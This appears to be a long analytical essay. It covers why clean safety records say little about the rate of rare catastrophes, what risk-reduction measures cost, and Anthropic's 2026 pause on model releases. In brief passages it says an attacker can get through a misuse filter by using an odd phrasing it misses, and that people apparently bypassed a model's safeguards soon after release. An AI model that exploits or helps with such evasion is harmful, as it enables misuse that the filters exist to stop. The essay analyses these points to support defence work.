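Suppose that a disaster has the same chance *p* in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would produce so clean a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

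*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. The approximation works for *n* above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

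Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and those eighty years are consistent with a yearly risk of almost 4 per cent. They are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, at which eighty years without nuclear use would happen only about once in 5,000 times. But they would happen 45 per cent of the time at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 92 per cent of the time at 0.1 per cent, so the record hardly helps us choose between those two.

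Only serious attempts count as trials of a defence against misuse. An AI company may have answered billions of requests without contributing to a catastrophe, but nearly all of them came from people who never wanted one, so they add little evidence about the defence. If there were only ten serious attempts and the defence stopped them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (the exact formula matters for so small a number). Where attempts are rare, as they seem to be in bioterrorism, a clean record may be due more to a lack of attackers than to the defence.

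### Testing for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers have long dealt with this arithmetic. American regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation from a civil aircraft's critical systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

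They ask what someone who knows nothing in advance about a program's failure rate should conclude after watching it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a disaster, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion such hours therefore requires a billion hours of observation first, or about 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must have more or less believed in those odds before the test began.

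Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system, testers had spent almost 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure had less than quadrupled. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

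A good history with similar products adds little either. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that it will work next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is about 92 per cent. An AI developer with ten safe releases can have roughly that much confidence in the next one, unless it has other evidence.

Adding layers does not avoid the problem, because testing cannot confirm that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but share a fault that makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and assuming independence would make the system look more than 300 times as safe as it is.

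Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs slowly in real use but testers can run them quickly, testing can demonstrate even extreme reliability. A system that gets one input a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, would need about 16 days of testing, compared with over a million years for an aircraft's control system. A filter that meets a few serious attempts a year seems to be such a system. But the staged attempts must resemble the real ones, and attackers choose the environment in which a filter has to work. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to carry a reliability estimate from one environment to another.

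In their guidelines at the time, British nuclear regulators told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

### Heavy-tailed harm

Counting failures is not enough, because they differ in size. Harm is heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total, and in extreme cases the largest event accounts for most of it. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 kill ten people each and one kills 100,000. The average is about 110 deaths per attack. A record of 100 attacks has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no large ones, and anyone relying on such a record would put the average at ten.

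Deaths from terrorism do have a heavy tail. The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed. They wanted to know whether an attack of that size was a fluke, and worked as follows:

1. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed 11 September itself, so that it could not raise its own estimated probability.
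2. They built 10,000 artificial records by drawing attacks at random from the real one, with repeats.
3. In each artificial record, they fitted a curve to the attacks that killed at least ten people.
4. From each curve, they calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more, and averaged the results.

Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance at 30 per cent using a curve called a power law, or 35 per cent when they also estimated from the data where the tail begins. Two other curves that fit about equally well gave 19 and 11 per cent. They therefore put the chance at 11 to 35 per cent and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. This range understates the uncertainty, since the estimate from a second database was 53 per cent.

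They then forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (the level of 2007) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

No single terrorist attack killed that many people in those years. In the middle row, the chance of a decade without such an attack was between 54 and 81 per cent, so the lack of one is very weak evidence about which curve is right.

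Extending the curves to catastrophic misuse is much riskier. Under Clauset and Woodard's power law, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare, and one that kills a million people is about 4,000 times as rare as one the size of 11 September. But attacks before 1998, which were mostly international, followed a flatter curve, on which the million-death attack is only about 240 times as rare. On that curve, attacks ten times as large also cause more deaths in total than the smaller ones, so the average harm depends on where the curve ends, and the data include no attacks that large. For chemical and biological weapons, the estimated chance of an attack the size of 11 September was 2.3 per cent over the whole period, with an interval from 0 to 8.5 per cent, because such attacks were rare at every size.

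### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a reply to Clauset and Woodard, points out that someone who relied only on history in 1864 would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years. Assassins killed Lincoln in 1865, Garfield in 1881 and McKinley in 1901. Even the cautious rule of three, applied to the 75 years since Washington took office, would have given an upper limit of only 1.6 expected killings over those 40 years.

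Terrorism itself changes quickly. The number of deadly attacks in Clauset and Woodard's database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Another reply under the same title objects that the intensity of terrorism can change greatly within several years, and Clauset and Woodard agree that their assumption of a steady process is unlikely to hold for long.

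Access, skill and tools can change faster still. Years without a disaster before a tool existed limit the plausible risk from older methods, but not the risk the tool adds. If only the last three years count, the exact version of the rule gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the yearly risk, which is too high to be useful. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches had long met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. In December 1989 AT&T installed new software in its long-distance switches, and on 15 January 1990 a fault in it disrupted the network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed over 180 years.

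Unlike a surgical complication, an attacker can also learn from the record. By 2001, American airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because past hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate. The men who planned the attacks of 11 September relied on that training. According to the 9/11 Commission, three of their pilots had also carried box cutters on reconnaissance flights without trouble. Cooperation had worked well against earlier hijackers, and for that reason it failed against people who studied it.

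### Average and worst-case reliability

Average reliability is how often a system works on ordinary inputs, and worst-case reliability is how often it works on the input an opponent would choose. Suppose a filter stops 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous test requests, and the ten it misses all use the same odd phrasing. Its average reliability is 99.9 per cent, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing gets through every time.

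Recent tests of AI models show how much average and consistent performance can differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The researchers selected starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

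Consistency still doesn't measure worst-case performance. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so an opponent who knew this would ask only about pictures.

Failures on longer tasks also cluster. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI agents attempted 50 tasks five times each. They passed 19.3 per cent of single runs and 13.8 per cent of the five-run sequences. If each run had independently had the same 19.3 per cent chance of success, they would have passed all five about once in 4,000 sequences. Of the 24 tasks they passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time, and one run is not enough to tell which tasks those are.

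Tests of dangerous behaviour have the same weakness. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) checks whether a model makes the same choices when testers repeat a prompt and when they change details that should not matter. If those choices are not stable, a benchmark cannot predict the model's behaviour even within its own narrow setting, let alone when someone is trying to change that behaviour.

### Near misses, fault trees, staged attacks and forecasts

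Defenders can learn from near misses before a disaster happens. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged his company to give operators new instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

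A near miss shows which defences failed and which one held, but it only modestly improves the estimate of how often all of them would fail. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts, 50 get past the first layer, five of those get past the second, and the third stops all five. Five successes in five trials are consistent with the third layer failing up to 45 per cent of the time, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.2 per cent. Counting only the absence of disasters in 1,000 attempts gives a limit of 0.3 per cent. Defenders do learn that five attackers reached the last layer, but only if they detect the near misses, and an attacker who gets halfway has good reason to hide it.

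Fault trees can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened from what is known about its parts. Engineers start from the disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must all occur, and roughly add them when any one would be enough. If an attacker needs both a dangerous design (1 in 100) and a supplier who does not check (1 in 20), the chance of getting both is 1 in 2,000. Multiplying assumes that the failures are independent, which may be wrong if they share a cause, and a tree includes only the paths to disaster that somebody thought of. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* uses the term "unexampled events" for those in the far tail of such a risk analysis.

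Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for missing branches in a fault tree by assuming that the system fails whenever the model is wrong. If the tree gives a risk of one in a million and there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits something fatal, the cautious estimate is about 1 per cent, and refining the numbers inside the tree barely changes it. This estimate is often far too high, since a missing branch need not lead to disaster, but it shows that the main uncertainty is whether the tree is complete.

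Red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, come closer to the worst case because the testers can adapt. When undercover testers got mock weapons past airport screeners in 2015, they proved the checkpoints were weak, which no count of safe flights could have done. Failed attacks show much less. If a hundred staged attacks fail, then by the rule of three the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and that limit holds only for attackers with the same skill, time and ideas as the testers. In biology, testers also have to stop well before the end of an attack, because nobody can rehearse the release of a pathogen.

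Expert forecasts can account for facts that no statistic covers, such as a change in what terrorists want, but they are hard to check. Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with results, and there are almost no results for catastrophes. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, decades without a catastrophe are likely under either estimate. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, subject experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Forecasters with excellent records on ordinary questions gave 9 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

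### Weak evidence of safety is not evidence of danger

None of this makes a catastrophe likely. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic and says the pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. For three independent layers with 100 clean trials each, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 per cent per layer. If all three failed that often, the chance of three clean records would be about one in 8,000, so an estimate that combines the three bounds is far more cautious than the 95 per cent label suggests.

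*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious numbers can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means starting from everything one knows. Someone who knows how hard it is to make a working biological weapon, and how few groups have tried, should use that knowledge as well as the count of years without a disaster. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent, eighty years without a disaster raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to 91 per cent.

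This is a good answer to anyone who treats the upper bound as a forecast. It gives less support to the claim that the record guarantees safety, because the reassurance now comes mostly from the starting beliefs, which new tools put in doubt. One careful person could put the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 1 per cent, and both estimates would be consistent with eighty years without a catastrophe. If nothing changed, the chance of a catastrophe over the next eighty years would be 8 per cent on the first estimate and 55 per cent on the second.

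## Choosing what to protect and at what price

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe without knowing whether the yearly risk is closer to 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. They also have to decide what to spend the money on and who should pay, and the people who pay are often not the ones who create the danger.

### Five ways to lower the risk

Suppose *I* people at large would cause mass harm if they could, and a share *a* of them can get the technology they need. Each of those has a chance *r* of succeeding in a year, and a success does harm *H*. The number of malicious people with access, *M* in the earlier formula, is then *I* × *a*. While the risk is small, the expected harm per year is about

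*I* × *a* × *r* × *H*.

| Measure | Example | What it lowers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Holding back an AI model | *a* | Harmless users, who lose the benefits, and companies, which lose sales |
| Find malicious actors | Infiltrating a violent group | *I*, through arrests | Taxpayers, everyone under surveillance, innocent suspects |
| Strengthen barriers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | *r* | Suppliers and their customers |
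| Detect early | Testing sewage for new viruses, combining records of odd orders | *r* before an attack, *H* after it | Taxpayers and the firms that share records |
| Recover | Vaccines, masks, backups | *H* | Taxpayers beforehand, and the victims whom help reaches too late |

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, but some cost far more to halve than others. In the earlier case of 100 million users, ten of them malicious, a restriction that costs each user $100 a year in lost benefits costs $10 billion a year in total, or $1 billion for each malicious user it keeps out. If nine of the ten can get equivalent help elsewhere, the cost is $10 billion for the one who can't. Checks on buyers of dangerous materials affect far fewer people. If 100,000 customers each lost $1,000 in time and paperwork, the cost would be $100 million.

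### Expected loss

The simplest spending rule is to buy a measure if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and has one chance in 1,000 of happening each year, so that the expected loss is $100 billion a year. A planner can choose among three measures, whose figures are invented:

- Screening orders for dangerous biological materials costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth.
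- Stockpiles and cleaner indoor air cost $40 billion a year and halve the harm.
- Restricting access to the strongest AI models costs $20 billion a year in lost benefits and cuts the chance by a fifth.

The table gives the yearly saving from each measure when the ones above it are already in place.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Saving if the yearly risk is 0.01% | Saving at 0.1% | Saving at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
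| Screen orders | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Stockpiles and clean air | $40 billion | $4.5 billion | $45 billion | $450 billion |
| Restrict access | $20 billion | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $90 billion |

At 0.1 per cent the planner should buy only the first two measures. Restricting access would just pay for itself on its own, but the other two leave an expected loss of only $45 billion. Preventing a fifth of that would save $9 billion, which is less than restricting access costs. At 1 per cent all three are worth buying. Whether to restrict access therefore depends on which figure is right, which eighty years of history cannot settle, but screening orders is worthwhile at either figure.

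Under the rule, one loss of $100 trillion every thousand years, on average, is no worse than a loss of $100 billion every year. But the world could absorb the yearly loss and might not survive the single one. Homeowners similarly pay insurers more than their expected loss from fire, because a fire would ruin them and the premium does not. A planner can also reasonably pay more than the expected loss, but the expected loss does not determine how much more.

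### Limits on tolerable risk

Under a scheme that Britain's Health and Safety Executive drew up for nuclear power in 1988 and later revised, no plant may expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, whatever its benefits. A yearly risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. This rule is stricter than comparing cost with expected loss. In the example, restricting access costs $20 billion and saves $9 billion, so a planner who compares the two would reject it, but an operator who had to spend up to three times the benefit would have to adopt it.

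A limit on each person's risk works badly for a catastrophe. If everyone on Earth faced a one in 10,000 chance each year of dying in the same event, the risk would be at the British limit, yet the expected toll would average about 800,000 deaths a year, with all the deaths coming in a single event. Regulators therefore also limit how often accidents that kill many people may happen. The same British agency suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at any one site. Dutch planners lower the allowed frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths.

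Even if the British limit on accident frequency fell only in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 50 million people would have to be rarer than once in five billion years. No test could confirm that, as the work on aircraft software showed. Nuclear regulators partly avoid the problem by also setting requirements that an inspector can check, such as that a plant's safety systems still work after any single component fails. A similar rule for AI companies would require that no single employee can copy the strongest model's weights.

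### Precaution and irreversible harm

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

Suppose that publishing an AI model's weights would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for ten years, with a 10 per cent chance that the model turns out to be dangerous and does $500 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $50 billion on average, so it passes the expected-loss test. If the developer instead waits a year for tests that reveal whether the model is dangerous, it gives up one year's benefits but publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.9 × $90 billion, or $81 billion, on average. Even if the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, waiting is worth about $60 billion.

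A company that hosts its model can withdraw it. If a dangerous model did $20 billion of harm in its first year before the company withdrew it, releasing at once would be worth $89 billion and waiting would be a mistake. If all $500 billion of harm came in that first year, releasing at once would be worth only $41 billion. So even when a company can withdraw its model, the case for waiting also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm.

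Delay can also do irreversible harm. If patients die because a useful tool has not been released, a planner has to count those deaths as well as deaths from attacks.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Critics of precaution say its logic justifies too much, because even a minute chance of a large enough harm seems to warrant any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a slight chance of it seems worth the money.

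The arithmetic gives such extreme results only if the planner also counts enormous numbers of possible future people. A one in a trillion yearly chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 0.008 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, close to what American agencies use, preventing it is worth about $80,000 a year. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, removing the same risk is worth $100 billion a year. Someone can reject counting future people this way and still accept the table above, which counts only about one year of the world's present output. A 0.1 per cent chance is not tiny either. About one American home in 400 has a reported fire each year, and most owners insure against it.

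Extreme precaution also argues against itself, because restrictions carry their own remote chances of vast harm, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole calculation. They argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases to work from, as a car insurer does, nor known rules, as a poker player does, so their probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. In their view, nobody knows how much benefit a restriction would prevent, or even whether it would raise or lower the risk. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions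 behind them turn out to be wrong.

This is a good reason to distrust the third row of the table, where the answer changes with the input, but governments still have to choose. A government that declines to spend $40 billion a year to halve the harm from a $100 trillion catastrophe is acting as if the yearly risk were below 0.08 per cent, even if it has never estimated that risk.

A better safeguard against Pascal's mugging is to ask what steps would lead to the claimed outcome, a test that a stranger's unexplained promise would fail. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, recommends examining how a catastrophe would actually happen, and predicts that the resulting measures will be less sweeping than either the alarmists or their critics suppose. Engineered pandemics pass this test reasonably well. Biologists can describe the route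 from intent to harm, a group with the intent has existed, and each of the five measures acts on an identifiable step.

### Liability and due care

A planner can use expected loss to work out how much spending on prevention would be best for everyone, but a company that bears only part of the loss will spend less. The usual remedy is to make the company pay for the rest. Varian shows that whether this works depends on how people's efforts combine.

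Under total effort, the person who can prevent failure most cheaply should pay for everyone else's losses. The others, knowing they will be compensated, then do nothing. This is fine because it is cheapest for that one person to do all the work.

The same rule fails under weakest link, where protection equals the smallest effort. If the law makes one person compensate another for any failure, whoever was at fault, the person guaranteed compensation has no reason to make an effort. Varian proposes a standard of due care, *x*\*, set at the level that is best for the whole group. Anyone who meets it owes nothing if the system fails, and anyone who falls short pays for the other's loss.

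Suppose person 2 meets the standard and person 1 makes a smaller effort, *x*. Person 1 then expects

*P*(*x*)*v*<sub>1</sub> − (1 − *P*(*x*))*v*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*.

(Varian's printed formula adds the middle term, but his next step requires subtracting it.) One more unit of effort gives person 1 a net gain of (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>)*P*′(*x*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>, where *P*′ is the resulting gain in reliability. At the best level for the group, (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>)*P*′(*x*\*) equals *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>. Each extra unit of protection adds less than the one before, so below the standard person 1's net gain is always more than *c*<sub>2</sub>. Person 1 therefore increases effort to *x*\* and stops there, because doing more than person 2 would achieve nothing.

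Suppose reliability follows the earlier formula, 1 − *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>, both people value the system at 1, and their costs are 0.1 and 0.5. Without liability they reach at best 50 per cent. If person 1 has to compensate person 2 for every failure, person 2 does nothing and reliability falls to zero. A due-care standard raises it to 70 per cent. This leaves person 2, who has the higher cost, slightly worse off than at 50 per cent, so a small payment from person 1 would make the efficient rule fairer too. Other equilibria remain possible, but with a legal standard everyone knows what level to expect of the others, which the students in the coordination experiments did not.

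DNA suppliers are a natural place to try this. A court could hold a supplier responsible for an attack that used its product if the supplier had skipped its checks, but not if it had checked properly.

The threat of paying damages afterwards is a weak deterrent against a true catastrophe, though. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's market value settled at around $1.3 trillion after its stock market debut in November 2026. If a court took all of it, the victims of a $100 trillion catastrophe would recover 1.3 per cent of their losses, and the courts might not survive such a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm. A standard of care for catastrophic risks therefore needs inspectors and penalties before anything has gone wrong.

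Dario Amodei has reached a similar view from inside the industry. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, that obeying safety regulations should not shield them from liability, and that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees.

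### Bostrom's policing and global governance

Bostrom doubts that ordinary measures would be enough against a technology that let one person devastate civilisation. Censorship only delays the spread of the knowledge, because others can rediscover it. Limits on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available, as glass is in his "easy nukes" thought experiment. Deterrence fails against people who do not care what happens to them.

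He thinks two changes would give general protection. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The other is global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. Where a single release could kill billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would endanger all the others.

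To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that at $140 per person per year it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year. If its only benefit were preventing catastrophes, it would cost far more than it saved at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, where the expected loss is $100 billion. At 1 per cent it would only about break even, even if it worked perfectly. But Bostrom thinks it would plausibly save money overall without preventing any catastrophe, because it would reduce ordinary crime and the cost of police, courts and prisons.

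The cost of such surveillance is a smaller objection than its potential for abuse. Bostrom writes that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority leave dissenters nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also thinks that after a few cities had been lost, people might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With his figure of 8,000 people in the residual, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

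Bostrom argues against waiting for a dangerous technology to appear before building the system, because surveillance on this scale takes years to build and a discovery could spread within days. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intends to activate it fully. He suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone sees a recording, and argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

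He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and calls his argument only one reason among many. The comparison is very sensitive to the estimated risks. If the system removed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe but added a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a permanent tyranny half as bad, it would gain nothing even if it were free. Since both outcomes could be irreversible, precaution alone does not favour the Panopticon.

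Meanwhile he recommends narrower steps, including background checks in some laboratories, tighter checks on customers, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of selling everyone a machine. He also wants funders to speed up protective technologies, such as air filtration and outbreak monitoring, relative to dangerous ones. He warns that these steps would cover only some threats and might work only for a time.

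### Resilience instead of a chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real but would put the defences elsewhere. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They use "resilience" for recovery after an attack and for anything else that makes a shock, such as the theft of a model, less likely to end in harm.

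In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against AI nonproliferation, starting with the difficulty of enforcing it. Nuclear controls have worked tolerably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they point out. The methods are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and they estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones. To keep restrictions working, governments would have to license releases, then restrict open models, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish.

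They also consider the approach brittle because it rests on a single chokepoint. One leak, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defenses. Restrictions can also create weak points. When a few approved companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

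For biology, they would put safeguards on the steps an attacker must take after getting the information, which still require materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to get past these checks to find the gaps. Such measures work whether the attacker learned from an AI model, a website or a university course.

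Their main precedent is computer security. The internet brought worms that cost billions of dollars, and teenagers took down leading websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving the way they delivered patches, while governments did not restrict computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders became their main users. By contrast, the American government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared what criminals would do with it, but later gave up. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

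Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is not very good at, whereas a restriction needs only an order from the executive, and its costs fall on the companies that seem to be at fault. Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for any measure that acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

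### Replies to the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI. Each defence may stop the same share of attempts, but if AI gives more people the skill to try, more attempts are likely to get through.

Computer security is also a precedent in which society could recover from early failures. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and that AI may upset it again. Society recovered because the damage was mostly lost money and working hours. An engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe before the defences caught up.

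A few months' delay is also more useful in some fields than in others. It is long enough to patch a browser, as the Firefox case showed, but not to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because limits on access cannot provide enough time to prepare biological defences. But it also means that the downstream defences have to be ready before the models are, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments have been slow to build them.

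Limiting access can be one of several defences. RAND's strategy combines safeguards on models with screening, early detection and medical response, and if the safeguards stop half of the attackers, the other defences have half as many to deal with. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is much more convincing against relying mainly on access limits than against using them as one layer. They acknowledge that restrictions might help in the short run and that evaluations before release could give defenders more time.

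Bostrom would add that resilience depends on having a chance to intervene. If a technology used only common materials and killed too fast for treatment, neither screening orders nor medical care would help. The reply is that nobody knows of such a technology, and building a Panopticon to guard against one that may never exist would restrict everybody on weak evidence.

Bostrom, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree on which protections should come first. Bostrom's narrower steps and Narayanan and Kapoor's downstream defences both include earlier warning of attacks and closer checks on biological materials. In the worked example, the screening of orders for such materials was the measure whose benefits most easily exceeded its cost.

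Kapoor and Narayanan leave open who should pay for resilience. They see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. The costs then fall on taxpayers, hospitals and laboratory suppliers, while AI companies keep the profits. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism, and a similar tax could pay for screening and stockpiles.

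### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay disclosing that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. The company had found that these "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CyberScoop's headline combines this pause with a separate decision to delay training. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains. The pause on releases has no fixed length.

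The pause limits access until Anthropic has strengthened a barrier. In the formula, it lowers *a* for a while so that *r* will be lower when the models come out. Anthropic loses sales during what Amodei calls "costly delays". Its customers, including biologists looking for treatments and security teams looking for flaws, still have Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the essay, so they lose only what the newer models would have added.

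Suppose this loss, to the company and its customers together, is $5 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by more than one in 20,000. If nine out of ten malicious users could get equivalent help from another company's model, the pause would prevent only a tenth of the catastrophes, so the chance that Anthropic's models would otherwise lead to one has to be ten times as high, or one in 2,000. The pause therefore becomes harder to justify as competitors catch up with Anthropic's unreleased models.

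Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* found the cautious roll-out justified, but noted that people apparently got past the safeguards shortly after the public release. Better filters are therefore not enough on their own, though a company that hosts its own model can keep improving them.

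The harshest criticism is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software developer. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the delays and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The products that bring in money came out on time, including Fable 5.2, which was released ten days before the company listed on the stock market. The author finds the link between warnings and fundraising suspicious but admits that it proves nothing. The timing does not show that the filters were adequate, and a company with a commercial motive could still be right to wait. The complaint about auditing is stronger, because customers and the public have to take Anthropic's word that the problem exists and that its safeguards fix it.

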